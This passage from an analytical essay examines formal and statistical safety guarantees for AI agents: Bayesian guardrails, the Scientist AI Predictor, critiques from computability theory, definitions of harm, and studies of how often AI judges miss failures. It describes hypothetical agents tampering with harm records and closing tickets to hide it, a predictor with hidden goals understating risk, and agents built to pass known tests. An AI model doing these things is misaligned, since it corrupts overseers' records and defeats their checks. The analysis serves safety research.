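Everything so far assumes realizability, which means that the true theory is among the hypotheses and starts with some weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a short critique of the bound, accepts the mathematics but argues that this assumption restates the safety problem. To check the assumption, the company would have to show that one of its hypotheses describes the world correctly in every detail relevant to harm. Anyone who could show that would already have most of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The critique adds that if the assumption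 fails, no approximate version of the bound remains.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of how badly a guardrail can go wrong when the true theory isn't among those it considers. The guardrail considers two theories of a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, but the coin is fair. The 60% is my choice; the argument works for any bias. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by around 100, which puts the odds at about $1.5^{100}$, or $4 \times 10^{17}$ to one, in favour of one of the two wrong theories. Later the odds will swing towards the other theory, and they never settle. Keeping several theories doesn't help, because the true one isn't among them.

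The paper offers a partial fallback. For independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, measured by relative entropy (roughly, how much worse they predict the data than the truth does). The critique is therefore too strong if it means that learning breaks down altogether, but it is right about the bound. A theory can predict 9,999 of 10,000 log entries perfectly and be wrong about the one that matters, and closeness averaged over the whole log puts no useful limit on that error.

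Another reply is to consider a vast range of hypotheses. In a later paper, Bengio and a larger group defend realizability by allowing causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, with more prior weight on shorter ones. Every known scientific theory could then be included, and nobody would have to check a particular world model. I find this a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity, but it makes the cautious bound much more restrictive. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text. Its prior is then around $10^{-301}$, and 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about $5 \times 10^{-303}$. A theory that matches the true one except that it predicts the next email will cause a disaster would fit all the data so far. It might take only 100 more bits,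 so its posterior would be about $10^{-30}$ of the true theory's, and the guardrail would have to keep it and block the email.

Bengio and colleagues mention the more modest possibility of deriving bounds from partial theories. People do something like this when they tell cautious stories about what could go wrong, without a complete account of the world. Such a bound wouldn't need any single hypothesis to be right about everything. The paper doesn't derive one, but the critique itself describes the remaining mathematical problems as tractable in principle.

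The proofs also require the list of theories to be countable. If the unknown is a failure rate that could be any number between 0 and 1, each exact value normally has a prior weight of zero, and no $\alpha$ is small enough. The company could round the rate to three decimal places, but then the true value probably isn't on the list. This looks to me like the least serious of the objections, because standard theorems show that the posterior still converges to the true value for many models with a fixed number of continuous parameters, and the set of all possible computer programs is countable anyway.

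Approximation error worries me more. No computer can calculate an exact posterior over so many theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate it. Bengio points out that these estimates can converge with more computation and don't need unlimited data. Until they converge, though, a small error can change the bound a lot. In the email example, if the network puts the impostor theory at 0.0003 instead of 0.001, a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.0004$ drops it, and the bound falls from 0.6 to 0.01. The network could be accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point on every theory and still make this mistake. An agent may also find such errors by searching for them.

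### When the records of harm are wrong

The predictor learns about harm from records, which can show no harm when harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that agree about everything except what the data track. On the *harm theory*, the data show harm when harm has occurred. On the *record theory*, they show harm when somebody has recorded it, whether or not it occurred. Both theories fit accurate records equally well, so even flawless record-keeping provides no evidence for the harm theory over the record theory.

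Suppose the server agent deletes some records and closes the ticket that would have reported the deletion. Under the harm theory, the data had a 99% chance of showing harm, and under the record theory, a 1% chance. If the two theories started out equally likely, the odds favour the record theory by 99 to 1 after one such incident and by about 9,800 to 1 after two. A guardrail with $\alpha = 0.0004$ then drops the harm theory.

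The theorem still holds. Its "true theory" is whatever process generated the data, which here is the record theory, so the guardrail correctly bounds the probability that somebody will *record* harm.

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail offers some protection. As long as the recording hasn't failed, a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ is very likely to keep both theories. If the harm theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. It has to block every attempt, because each success by the agent makes the next one easier.

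It also doesn't help with accidental gaps in the records. If the agent emails customer data to an outsider and nobody finds out, the incident is recorded as a harmless email, and the predictor learns that such emails are harmless, just as it would if someone had tampered with the records. The predictor can cover a harm that the rules don't mention, but only if people notice at least some harms like it.

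### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

If training has given a neural network that estimates harm goals of its own, the network might also deliberately understate the risk of actions that serve those goals. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the Scientist AI to avoid this. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that the right kind of training is very unlikely to produce such a network.

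The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "the vendor wrote that the archive command is safe" from "the archive command is safe". This lets it use human writing as evidence about the world without learning to imitate writers who have goals. A guardrail around the Predictor withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

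The safety argument depends mainly on *consequence-invariant* training. Training may penalise the Predictor for a wrong forecast, but may not reward, penalise or select it for what happens after people see its answers. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning from results, as well as less obvious feedback, such as a company trying five trained versions on its customers and keeping the one with the fewest complaints.

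An example from the paper shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A number goes up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor outputs a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the number will go up, that output becomes the true probability. Every such forecast is correct, so a Predictor could steer the number towards 10 without making an error.

The formal definition uses relabellings of future events that leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping up and down in this game. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat the relabelled situation the same way. If it pushes the number up from 5, it must push it down from −5, so it can't steer towards 10 from both sides. It could still steer towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and also say outsiders would find it hard to check the property from a system's answers. They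 require the training process to have this symmetry but don't expect a half-trained Predictor to have it.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, explain how they would train the Predictor on forecasts that influence events. For many possible answers, they would ask how probable an event would be *if* the Predictor gave that answer. They say that ensuring the replies are accurate is an open problem.

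### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

Let $H$ be the harmful event, $P_n$ the posterior after $n$ pieces of data, and $Q$ a Predictor behind its guardrail. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Bengio and colleagues measure the risk that $Q$ adds by

$$a_H(Q) = \max\Big(0,\; \text{log-odds}_{P_n}[H \mid \text{use } Q] - \text{log-odds}_{P_n}[H \mid \text{always withhold}]\Big),$$

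and call $Q$ *dangerous* if this exceeds a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, that the designers choose. If the harm has a probability of one in 10,000 when the Predictor never answers and one in 1,000 when it does, the added risk is about 2.3. The Predictor is then dangerous if the limit is 1, but not if it is 3.

The main result, Theorem 5.26, groups Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. It states that at every stage of training,

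$$\Pr[\text{the Predictor is dangerous}] \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band of random, untrained networks. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If, in every band, at most one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

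The proof takes only a few lines. Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall share is a weighted average of the shares in the bands, so the same bound applies to it. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic, given the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. It is reassuring only if $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are both small.

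For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they argue that training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors, because the consequences of their answers play no part in it. It could still favour them by accident, if they shared some property that training does reward. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm to 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any particular one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

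They present this figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors might well have a common cause. A Predictor that didn't treat growing emotional dependence as harmful could make all 10,000 errors because of that one misconception. If one Predictor in 100 in some band had the misconception, and it was enough to cause the harm, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 1%, however many messages the harm took. According to the paper's appendix, the argument for rarity can fail in this way if the harmful errors lie in directions that many networks with the same loss share. Bengio and colleagues expect such coordinated misunderstandings to be rare, but haven't shown this for any particular harm.

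Experiments could refute the assumption more easily than confirm it. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of loss, since finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large. If researchers find none, they may have examined too few Predictors. They would also need special sampling methods to study the bands in which training ends up, because random networks almost never have a low loss.

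### Safe according to the posterior

The theorem holds even if the true theory isn't on the list, because it defines danger by the posterior rather than by what happens. This avoids the realizability objection but weakens the meaning of "safe". Suppose the archive command erases records on the company's new storage system. If the data contain nothing about this system and the posterior puts the risk of loss near zero, an honest Predictor will predict that the command is harmless. The records will disappear, and the Predictor will still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation, and say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

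The newer argument also drops the cautious maximum. Its Predictor estimates the posterior probability, which in the email example is the average, 0.0023, rather than the impostor theory's 0.6. The designers can compensate with a strict threshold, but Proposition 4.5 no longer applies.

Small risks can also add up, because the guardrail evaluates each answer separately while danger depends on all of them together. If each answer may add 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the effects accumulate, 500 answers can add 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over the whole deployment. Given that assumption, a simpler result that doesn't use $C_{\text{bad}}$ shows that the Predictor's added risk ends up within the limit as its answers approach the posterior. The main theorem adds a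 claim about the imperfect Predictors that training produces along the way.

The designers also choose $H$, which they can write in ordinary language. The posterior can give weight to several readings of it, but Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know which harms the designers should choose. A leak of customer records counts as a harm only if some reading of $H$ with enough weight includes it. This supports a narrower claim than saying that nobody has to write the harm down.

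LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It excludes deliberate misuse and larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. The second exclusion partly answers another complaint in *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, that no theorem about training can stop someone from turning a predictor into an agent. The critique supports this complaint with two remarks from the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, where they describe ordinary language models and not the Scientist AI. But the complaint is still valid, because the server agent is the kind of system a company would want to build around such a Predictor.

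The published case contains proofs and proposed experiments, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. One proposal is to train an existing language model further with the new objective and data, and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. A good result would be encouraging, but it would test only part of the argument, because the argument assumes that the Predictor starts as a random network and not as one that has already learned to imitate people.

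## The view that a guarantee ends where its specification ends

A proof over a world model needs a formula for harm, a test needs an assessor who can recognise harm, and LawZero's Predictor needs an event $H$. In each case somebody has to supply an idea of harm, and sceptics argue that the guarantee covers only what that idea includes. Many of them also doubt that anyone can write a useful specification for the most serious risks, or that a proof about a model would hold in the real world.

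### Proofs about symbols and harms in the world

A proof derives its conclusion from rules and starting values. For a computer program, the programming language supplies the rules by fixing what each instruction does, and the memory holds the starting values. No one has a complete set of rules for the world outside the program. As *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) stresses, proving software correct shows that the code matches its specification but not that the specification matches the world.

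The Perseverance rover shows how much a guarantee can leave out. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck on the software for its 2021 landing on Mars. They could rule out certain bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

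Sceptics add that modellers often can't get the starting values they need. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to someone, a modeller would need to know the state of some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, leading researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. Scientists at Google later spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at that level of detail would require about a million times as much.

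Ammann and other supporters of world models reply that a proof can use true limits instead of exact values. If engineers know that a server room stays below 50 degrees, they can prove things that depend on that limit without knowing the exact temperature. Supporters also recommend proofs over short periods, which require less prediction. They point out that every safety method rests on some model, and that an auditor can at least read the assumptions of a formal one.

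This seems a fair answer to the general complaint about symbols, because the complaint applies to every method. It helps less with possibilities that the modellers left out. An auditor who reads a model of the company's servers can easily miss an access token that the model doesn't describe.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He does not oppose formal methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test their programs, and he wants verification to be part of a larger portfolio.

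For the server agent, though, the two activities overlap a lot. The administrators found the route through the clean-up script by writing down every permission, and a meeting about threats might have missed it. The formal model is worth the effort here because the permissions are few and exact. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is stronger where the modellers would have to guess most of the rules.

### Biology and human psychology

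Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to verify that whatever they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds calls this a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material already in the human body does, and verifying the effects of new material would take quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

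Supporters answer with a more conservative specification. A virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone, so one could model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres rather than a whole body. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 relevant human ones, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. The machine would refuse anything that might get in, including some useful gene therapies. Supporters admit that even this is too hard at present.

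If this worked, the proof would cover every way the modelled proteins could get a virus into a human cell, including ways no virologist has thought of, provided that no virus gets in through several proteins acting together in a way the pairs don't reveal. But the specification is now "cannot enter a human cell", so a virus that destroys wheat would pass, as would a gene that makes a harmless bacterium produce a toxin. The specification became tractable because it no longer tries to define harm, and it therefore leaves out every harm that doesn't depend on entering a human cell.

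Specification writers cannot simply add the missing harms. In the comments below *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), which lists projects for the field, Hatfield-Dodds proposes the exercise of specifying a biology laboratory so that unsafe outcomes are blocked but the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research is not. Work on defending against a pathogen can involve many of the same materials and steps as work on spreading one, and the difference may lie in what people intend to do later.

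Human psychology is even harder to model. If we assume an on-call engineer might do anything in response to a message, no message is provably safe, and nobody has offered a narrower model of people that is plainly sound. Supporters largely concede this. They don't expect to build safe chatbots by these methods, because natural language is too open-ended, and they point to power grids, supply chains and security software instead.

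Sceptics are frustrated that supporters cite AI that might manipulate people or escape control to show why guarantees matter, but cite power grids to show that they are feasible. They ask what share of valuable work the method would cover if companies used AI only where a proof was possible. They also ask why anyone would plan a runtime monitor if the guarantee were real. That objection is weak, because the guarantee holds only if its model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. The question about coverage is much stronger. Supporters can reply that many narrow applications add up, and that verified software would leave a dangerous AI fewer systems to break into. Those benefits would be worth having, but they would not make it harder for an agent to fool the engineer who approves its requests.

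### Accidents in which every part meets its requirements

Hatfield-Dodds also holds that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it, and recommends the opening chapters of *Engineering a Safer World* by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson argues that engineers often confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it meets its requirements. Accidents can happen even when every component is reliable, if the requirements are wrong or the components interact in a way nobody considered.

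One of Leveson's cases is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Its software was designed to cut the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt could make the sensors send a brief false signal. According to the most probable explanation, the software stored that signal and acted on it about 40 metres up, switching off the engines. Engineers had known about the false signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. On Leveson's account, the legs and the software both met their requirements.

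A proof that the software met those requirements would have succeeded, and the lander would still have crashed. If the specification had instead covered the outcome, such as "the lander reaches the ground at a safe speed", and the model had let the sensors send false signals at any time, the verifier would have returned the crash as a counterexample. Somebody did know that the sensors could send false signals, so the accident is strong evidence against verifying components one at a time and weaker evidence against the kind of proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want. It also shows that such a proof could fail if the people who knew about the sensors didn't tell the people who built the model.

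### A bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet that nobody would attempt the project, that it would fail in design or manufacture, or that the lock would turn out to be pickable. One of Dalrymple's co-authors accepted, putting up 1,000 dollars against Hatfield-Dodds's 10,000. At those odds, Hatfield-Dodds needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

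He wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has a formally verified lock design, with a proof that it resists mechanical picking, and has made at least three consistent copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock may study the design in advance. If the locks exist by then, his opponent wins provided that credible expert attempts to pick them have failed by the end of 2027. As of October 2026, the first deadline is nearly three months away.

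Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet if nobody builds a lock, even if nobody tries, so his winning wouldn't reveal much about what is possible. The argument over terms may be more instructive. Somebody asked what "pick" means. A robot arm that takes the master key from the owner's pocket opens the lock without damaging it, but presumably shouldn't count, while a new device that works on the mechanism in a way no locksmith has seen probably should. Another participant thought that any definition would have holes nobody had anticipated, so even for a lock, the bettors relied on a human arbiter to settle disputes and recognize a failure on seeing it.

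### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some sceptics believe that mathematics settles the matter. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, starts from a theorem that Rice published in 1953. It concerns what programs do, as opposed to how people have written them. Let $\varphi_x$ be the function that program $x$ computes, and let $P$ be the set of functions that count as safe. If some computable functions are in $P$ and others aren't, then no procedure can take an arbitrary program $x$ and always decide correctly whether

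$$\varphi_x \in P.$$

No checker can correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether it will delete a server's customer records. For any program $B$, we can write an agent that runs $B$ to the end and then deletes the records. This agent deletes the records if and only if $B$ finishes, so a checker that was right about every agent could tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

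The theorem rules out a checker that is right about *all* programs, but not one that sometimes rejects a safe program. The company could use a checker that approves only agents with no permission, direct or indirect, to delete customer records. As long as the permissions work as described, this checker never approves a dangerous agent. It does reject some harmless ones, such as an agent that has the permission but would never use it.

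Engineers can also write a program so that a proof is possible. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, did this and proved that their code matches its specification. This approach doesn't need a proof method that works for every program, and neither does Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier, which can reject any output it can't prove safe.

Rice's theorem also gives little support to the view that a guarantee ends where its specification ends. The theorem concerns whether an algorithm can decide if a program satisfies a given property $P$. Even a perfect checker for "deletes no customer record" would not detect a program that emails customer records.

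### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In two 2026 preprints, Gumbau Mezquita and Hasan try to prove stronger limits. Neither preprint shows any sign of having passed peer review. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, treats each interaction as a string of bits $x$ that encodes an input, the system's output and a policy. $P(x)$ means that the output satisfies the policy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a million random bits almost certainly has a complexity of about a million.

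Hasan assumes that compliant cases are plentiful. For some constant $d$ and infinitely many lengths $m$, at least $2^{m-d}$ of the $2^m$ strings of that length comply. Fewer than $2^{m-d}$ strings have a complexity below $m-d$, so at least one compliant string must be that complex or more. The verifier is any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. The theorem states that, for every large enough $n$, such a system can't prove any statement of the form

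$$P(x) \;\text{ and }\; K(x) > n.$$

To see why, suppose the system proved such a statement for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. One could write a program that goes through the system's proofs until it finds the statement, and then prints $x$. If the search takes 10,000 bits of code and specifying $n$ takes a few dozen more, a program of just over 10,000 bits prints $x$. But the statement was supposed to be true, so no program shorter than a million bits can print $x$.

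The argument is sound, and essentially the one Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But it doesn't support Hasan's further conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. The system can't prove the combined statement because it can't prove that $K(x)$ is large. It may still be able to prove $P(x)$ on its own, which is all the company wants.

Suppose the policy is that a command must not begin with the word "delete". A verifier can read the first six letters and ignore the rest, even if it is a million random characters. Most strings comply, so Hasan's assumption holds, and the verifier can certify every compliant command however complex it is. The same is true of any policy that a program can check in finite time, because a record of the check serves as a proof. For policies that no program can check, some compliant cases may well have no proof,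 but that follows from older results and doesn't depend on how complex the cases are.

Hasan's practical advice is to attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible, and Dalrymple and colleagues would agree. But the verifier in the theorem already checks such proofs, and if a compliant case really had no proof in the verifier's system, nobody could attach one.

### An argument from self-modification

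Gumbau Mezquita distinguishes a fixed system from one that rewrites itself. For the fixed case, he uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot as well as Rice's. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary property, written in first-order logic, holds in *every* finite configuration of hardware and surroundings. He accepts that a computer can decide the question for one particular finite configuration by exhaustive search. That is the case that matters to the company, which has one set of servers. But checking even one finite system is intractable in the worst case, just as no computer could search all of the finitely many positions in chess. Engineers can try to avoid the worst case by keeping the system simple.

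For the second case, let $\Phi$ be a rule that turns each program into its next version. The main theorem is that, under certain conditions on $\Phi$ and $P$, no procedure can decide for every program whether it keeps its status when it updates, so that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can decide whether a program's next version will be safe, even if the current version is known to be safe. Lasting certification would then be possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and such systems would no longer be general.

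The preprint's example contradicts the corollary. The example calls a program "safe" if it answers every input, and each update produces a program that answers at most the input 0, so an updated program is never safe. A program therefore keeps its status after an update exactly when it was already unsafe, and no procedure can decide that for every program, as the theorem states. But if a program is known to be safe, deciding whether it will stay safe is trivial, because the next version is always unsafe.

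Without the corollary, nothing rules out lasting certification of a system that keeps changing. Suppose the server agent rewrites its instructions every night but always works behind a permission layer that it can't alter. Its behaviour may never settle, but a single proof about the layer still covers the deletion of records by every future version. No general method works for all programs and all updates, but the company needs a proof only for this agent and this way of updating it. Gumbau Mezquita says that the results don't show self-modifying systems to be unsafe, and regards measures such as shielding and proof-carrying code as necessary compromises.

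He also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. That may be a problem for a supervisor that forms its own judgement about the first AI's behaviour, but not for a proof checker, which can be a small, fixed program because the supervised AI has to do the hard work of finding the proof.

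The last theorem in the preprint concerns verifiers that look only at a system's behaviour on a finite list of inputs. If such a verifier approves every system that behaves correctly on its list, it will approve some system that misbehaves on every other input. The theorem is correct, because a designer who knows the list can build such a system. It doesn't apply to a verifier that examines the code. It doesn't refute the statistical bounds either, since those require testers to draw their tasks at random rather than from a list that the agent's developers have seen. An agent built to pass 3,000 known tasks and fail all others would almost certainly fail the first newly drawn one. The theorem is a good reason to draw the test tasks only after the developers have finished the agent.

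## Whether failures nobody listed can be recognised or counted

The sceptics' objection would be much weaker if a specification could cover every harm. A company could then write "the agent harms nobody" and rely on a general definition of harm. Somebody would still have to apply that definition to each session, and the company would still want to know how much harm its tests had missed.

### A general definition of harm

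Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition that lists no harms at all. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how some affect others. One variable is the outcome $o$ for a particular person, and each outcome has a utility $u(o)$ between 0 and 1. There is also a *default utility* $d$, roughly what the person could normally expect. An event harms the person if

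- $u(o) < d$, and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$.

Suppose a customer's records can stay private, with utility 1, or leak, with utility 0.2, and the default utility is 1. The server agent emails the records to an outsider. The resulting utility is below the default, and the records would have stayed private without the email. The email therefore harmed the customer, although nobody had written a rule about email.

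Whether the agent caused a loss depends on how causation is defined. Suppose the agent deletes the records at eleven, and the clean-up script would otherwise have deleted them at midnight. If we compare only whether the records would exist the next morning, the agent did no harm, because they would have been gone either way. Beckers and colleagues let the analyst hold some facts fixed as they actually were, such as the fact that the script deleted nothing at midnight because no records were left. With that fact fixed, the records would have survived if the agent had not deleted them, so the agent caused the loss.

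The definition requires somebody to supply the variables, equations, utilities and default. If the only outcomes in the model are "records present" and "records missing", the definition can't count the leak as a harm. The company no longer has to list harmful actions, but it has to list outcomes and decide how bad each one is, unless a system can learn this from data. People can also disagree about the default. Leaving no tip harms an American waiter, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a country where nobody tips, even though the causal structure is the same.

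In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and drives into the safety fence instead, which injures Bob, the driver, less than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob isn't injured, the car harmed him, because one can hold fixed that no collision took place, and he would then have been unhurt if the car hadn't hit the fence. A guardrail that blocked every harmful action would therefore have kept the car away from the fence and let it hit the stationary car, injuring Bob more.

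Beckers and colleagues therefore add a notion of *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative wouldn't have turned out worse. With only two options in the model, driving into the fence isn't a strict harm. But Bob says he could have steered round the stationary car if his own car had alerted him. If the modeller believes him and adds this option, the car did strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues claim to show exactly where the two sides disagree, not to settle the dispute.

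*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a rival definition and argues that the causal definition counts too much as harm. In one of its examples, Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin. A thief then robs Robin, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Under the causal definition, Batman harmed Robin. In the later journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues accept this and reply that causing harm doesn't imply blame. Even if they are right, a company that counted every such omission as a failure might find that no agent passed its tests.

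Rival definitions of harm have their own problems. Under one common definition, a treatment harms a patient who would have done better with the alternative. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, apply this definition to three imaginary ways of treating latent tuberculosis.

| Treatment | What happens to patients |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die; 5/6 keep the latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis; 1/2 recover, with side effects |
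| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics; 1/6 recover without side effects |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A guardrail that compared options in pairs and always preferred the one that harmed fewer people could therefore prefer strong antibiotics to nothing, weak to strong, and nothing to weak. Sawant and Stensrud would compare average utilities instead, which can't produce such a cycle but lets a benefit to one patient offset an injury to another.

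Beckers and colleagues' first definition of harm covers a single person in a deterministic model, and *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends it to probabilities and groups. Somebody must make several judgements about a session before any of these definitions can classify it. In practice, a company that wants a broad specification will probably ask an assessor whether anything harmful happened.

### How a missed harm weakens a bound

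An assessor may notice harms that nobody wrote down, but perhaps not all of them. Let $p$ be the probability that a session is harmful and $q$ the probability that the assessor notices when it is. If she raises no false alarms, she flags sessions at a rate of $pq$. After 3,000 independent sessions with no flags, the zero-failure bound applies to this product:

$$pq \le 0.001 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \le \frac{0.001}{q}.$$

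The bound on harm is therefore 0.1% only if she notices every harm. If she notices one unlisted harm in ten, the bound on unlisted harm is 1%, and the testers would need 30,000 sessions without a flag to bring it back to 0.1%. If she notices none, no number of sessions can limit $p$.

An average value of $q$ can give the wrong bound when the assessor notices some kinds of failure more often than others. Suppose she notices 95% of deletions and 10% of leaks. The company tests her on sessions with nine deletions for every leak, and she catches 86.5% of the failures. Using that figure for $q$, the company claims a bound of about 0.12%. But if the real agent's only failures are leaks, $q$ is 10% and the correct bound is 1%.

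Testers can measure $q$ only on sessions they already know to be harmful. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines an AI judge's missed-attack rate as the probability that the judge passes an input labelled "malicious". A team can bound this rate from a labelled sample, much as it bounds the agent's failure rate. But somebody had to recognise each attack to label it, so the bound doesn't extend to kinds of attack missing from the labels.

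Testers can partly overcome this problem by planting harms that they know about but haven't told the assessor about. If she catches most of them, that is some evidence that she would also catch harms nobody listed. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the unlisted harms resemble the planted ones.

### How often AI judges miss failures

Human assessors can't easily keep up with millions of test tasks, so companies have reason to use language models as judges instead. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six such judges on runs by agents that look up patients' results and order drugs and tests. Each of the 416 faulty runs was a copy of a correct run with one planted error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. The judges assessed both versions, and Ghafouri measured how much more often they flagged the faulty one. The figures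 below are for judges told to examine each step.

| What the judges saw | Extra flags, in percentage points, if the error left the final answer unchanged | Extra flags if the error changed the answer | Share of correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| The agent's commands as well | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| The record system's replies as well | 81 | 68 | 7% |

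The first row shows why a detection rate means little by itself. A judge that flags half of all runs will catch about half of the faulty ones by chance. The benchmark's own grader, which isn't an AI judge, accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check.

The wording of the instructions mattered much less than the evidence the judges saw. Judges who saw everything, including the agent's reasoning, scored 80 and 69 extra points when asked only whether the agent had done the task correctly and safely, and 83 and 65 when given a clinical safety checklist. This supports the advocates of broad specifications, since the judges seem not to have needed a list. However, all the errors belonged to eight types that Ghafouri had thought of, and most would be familiar to anyone who had read about medication errors. When Ghafouri combined the judges with a rule-based checker that could see the full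 record, they caught 97% of the planted errors.

*StepShield* (2026) tests missing categories more directly. Removing every example of one category of bad behaviour from an AI judge's prompt lowered its score by an average of 0.02. In a comparable test, the score of a filter with fixed rules fell by an average of 0.07, and by 0.14 for attacks through the software supply chain. Language models apparently handle omitted categories better than fixed rules do. But the model behind the judge was presumably trained on descriptions of supply-chain attacks, so the test doesn't show how well it would recognise a harm that nobody has described.

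*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports much worse results for a real product, an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. People who read all the transcripts in one batch found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught. The AI judge could score conversations only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and 15 of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers eventually found fitted none of these categories. In one test conversation, a customer with dairy items already in the cart mentions a dairy allergy, then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway.

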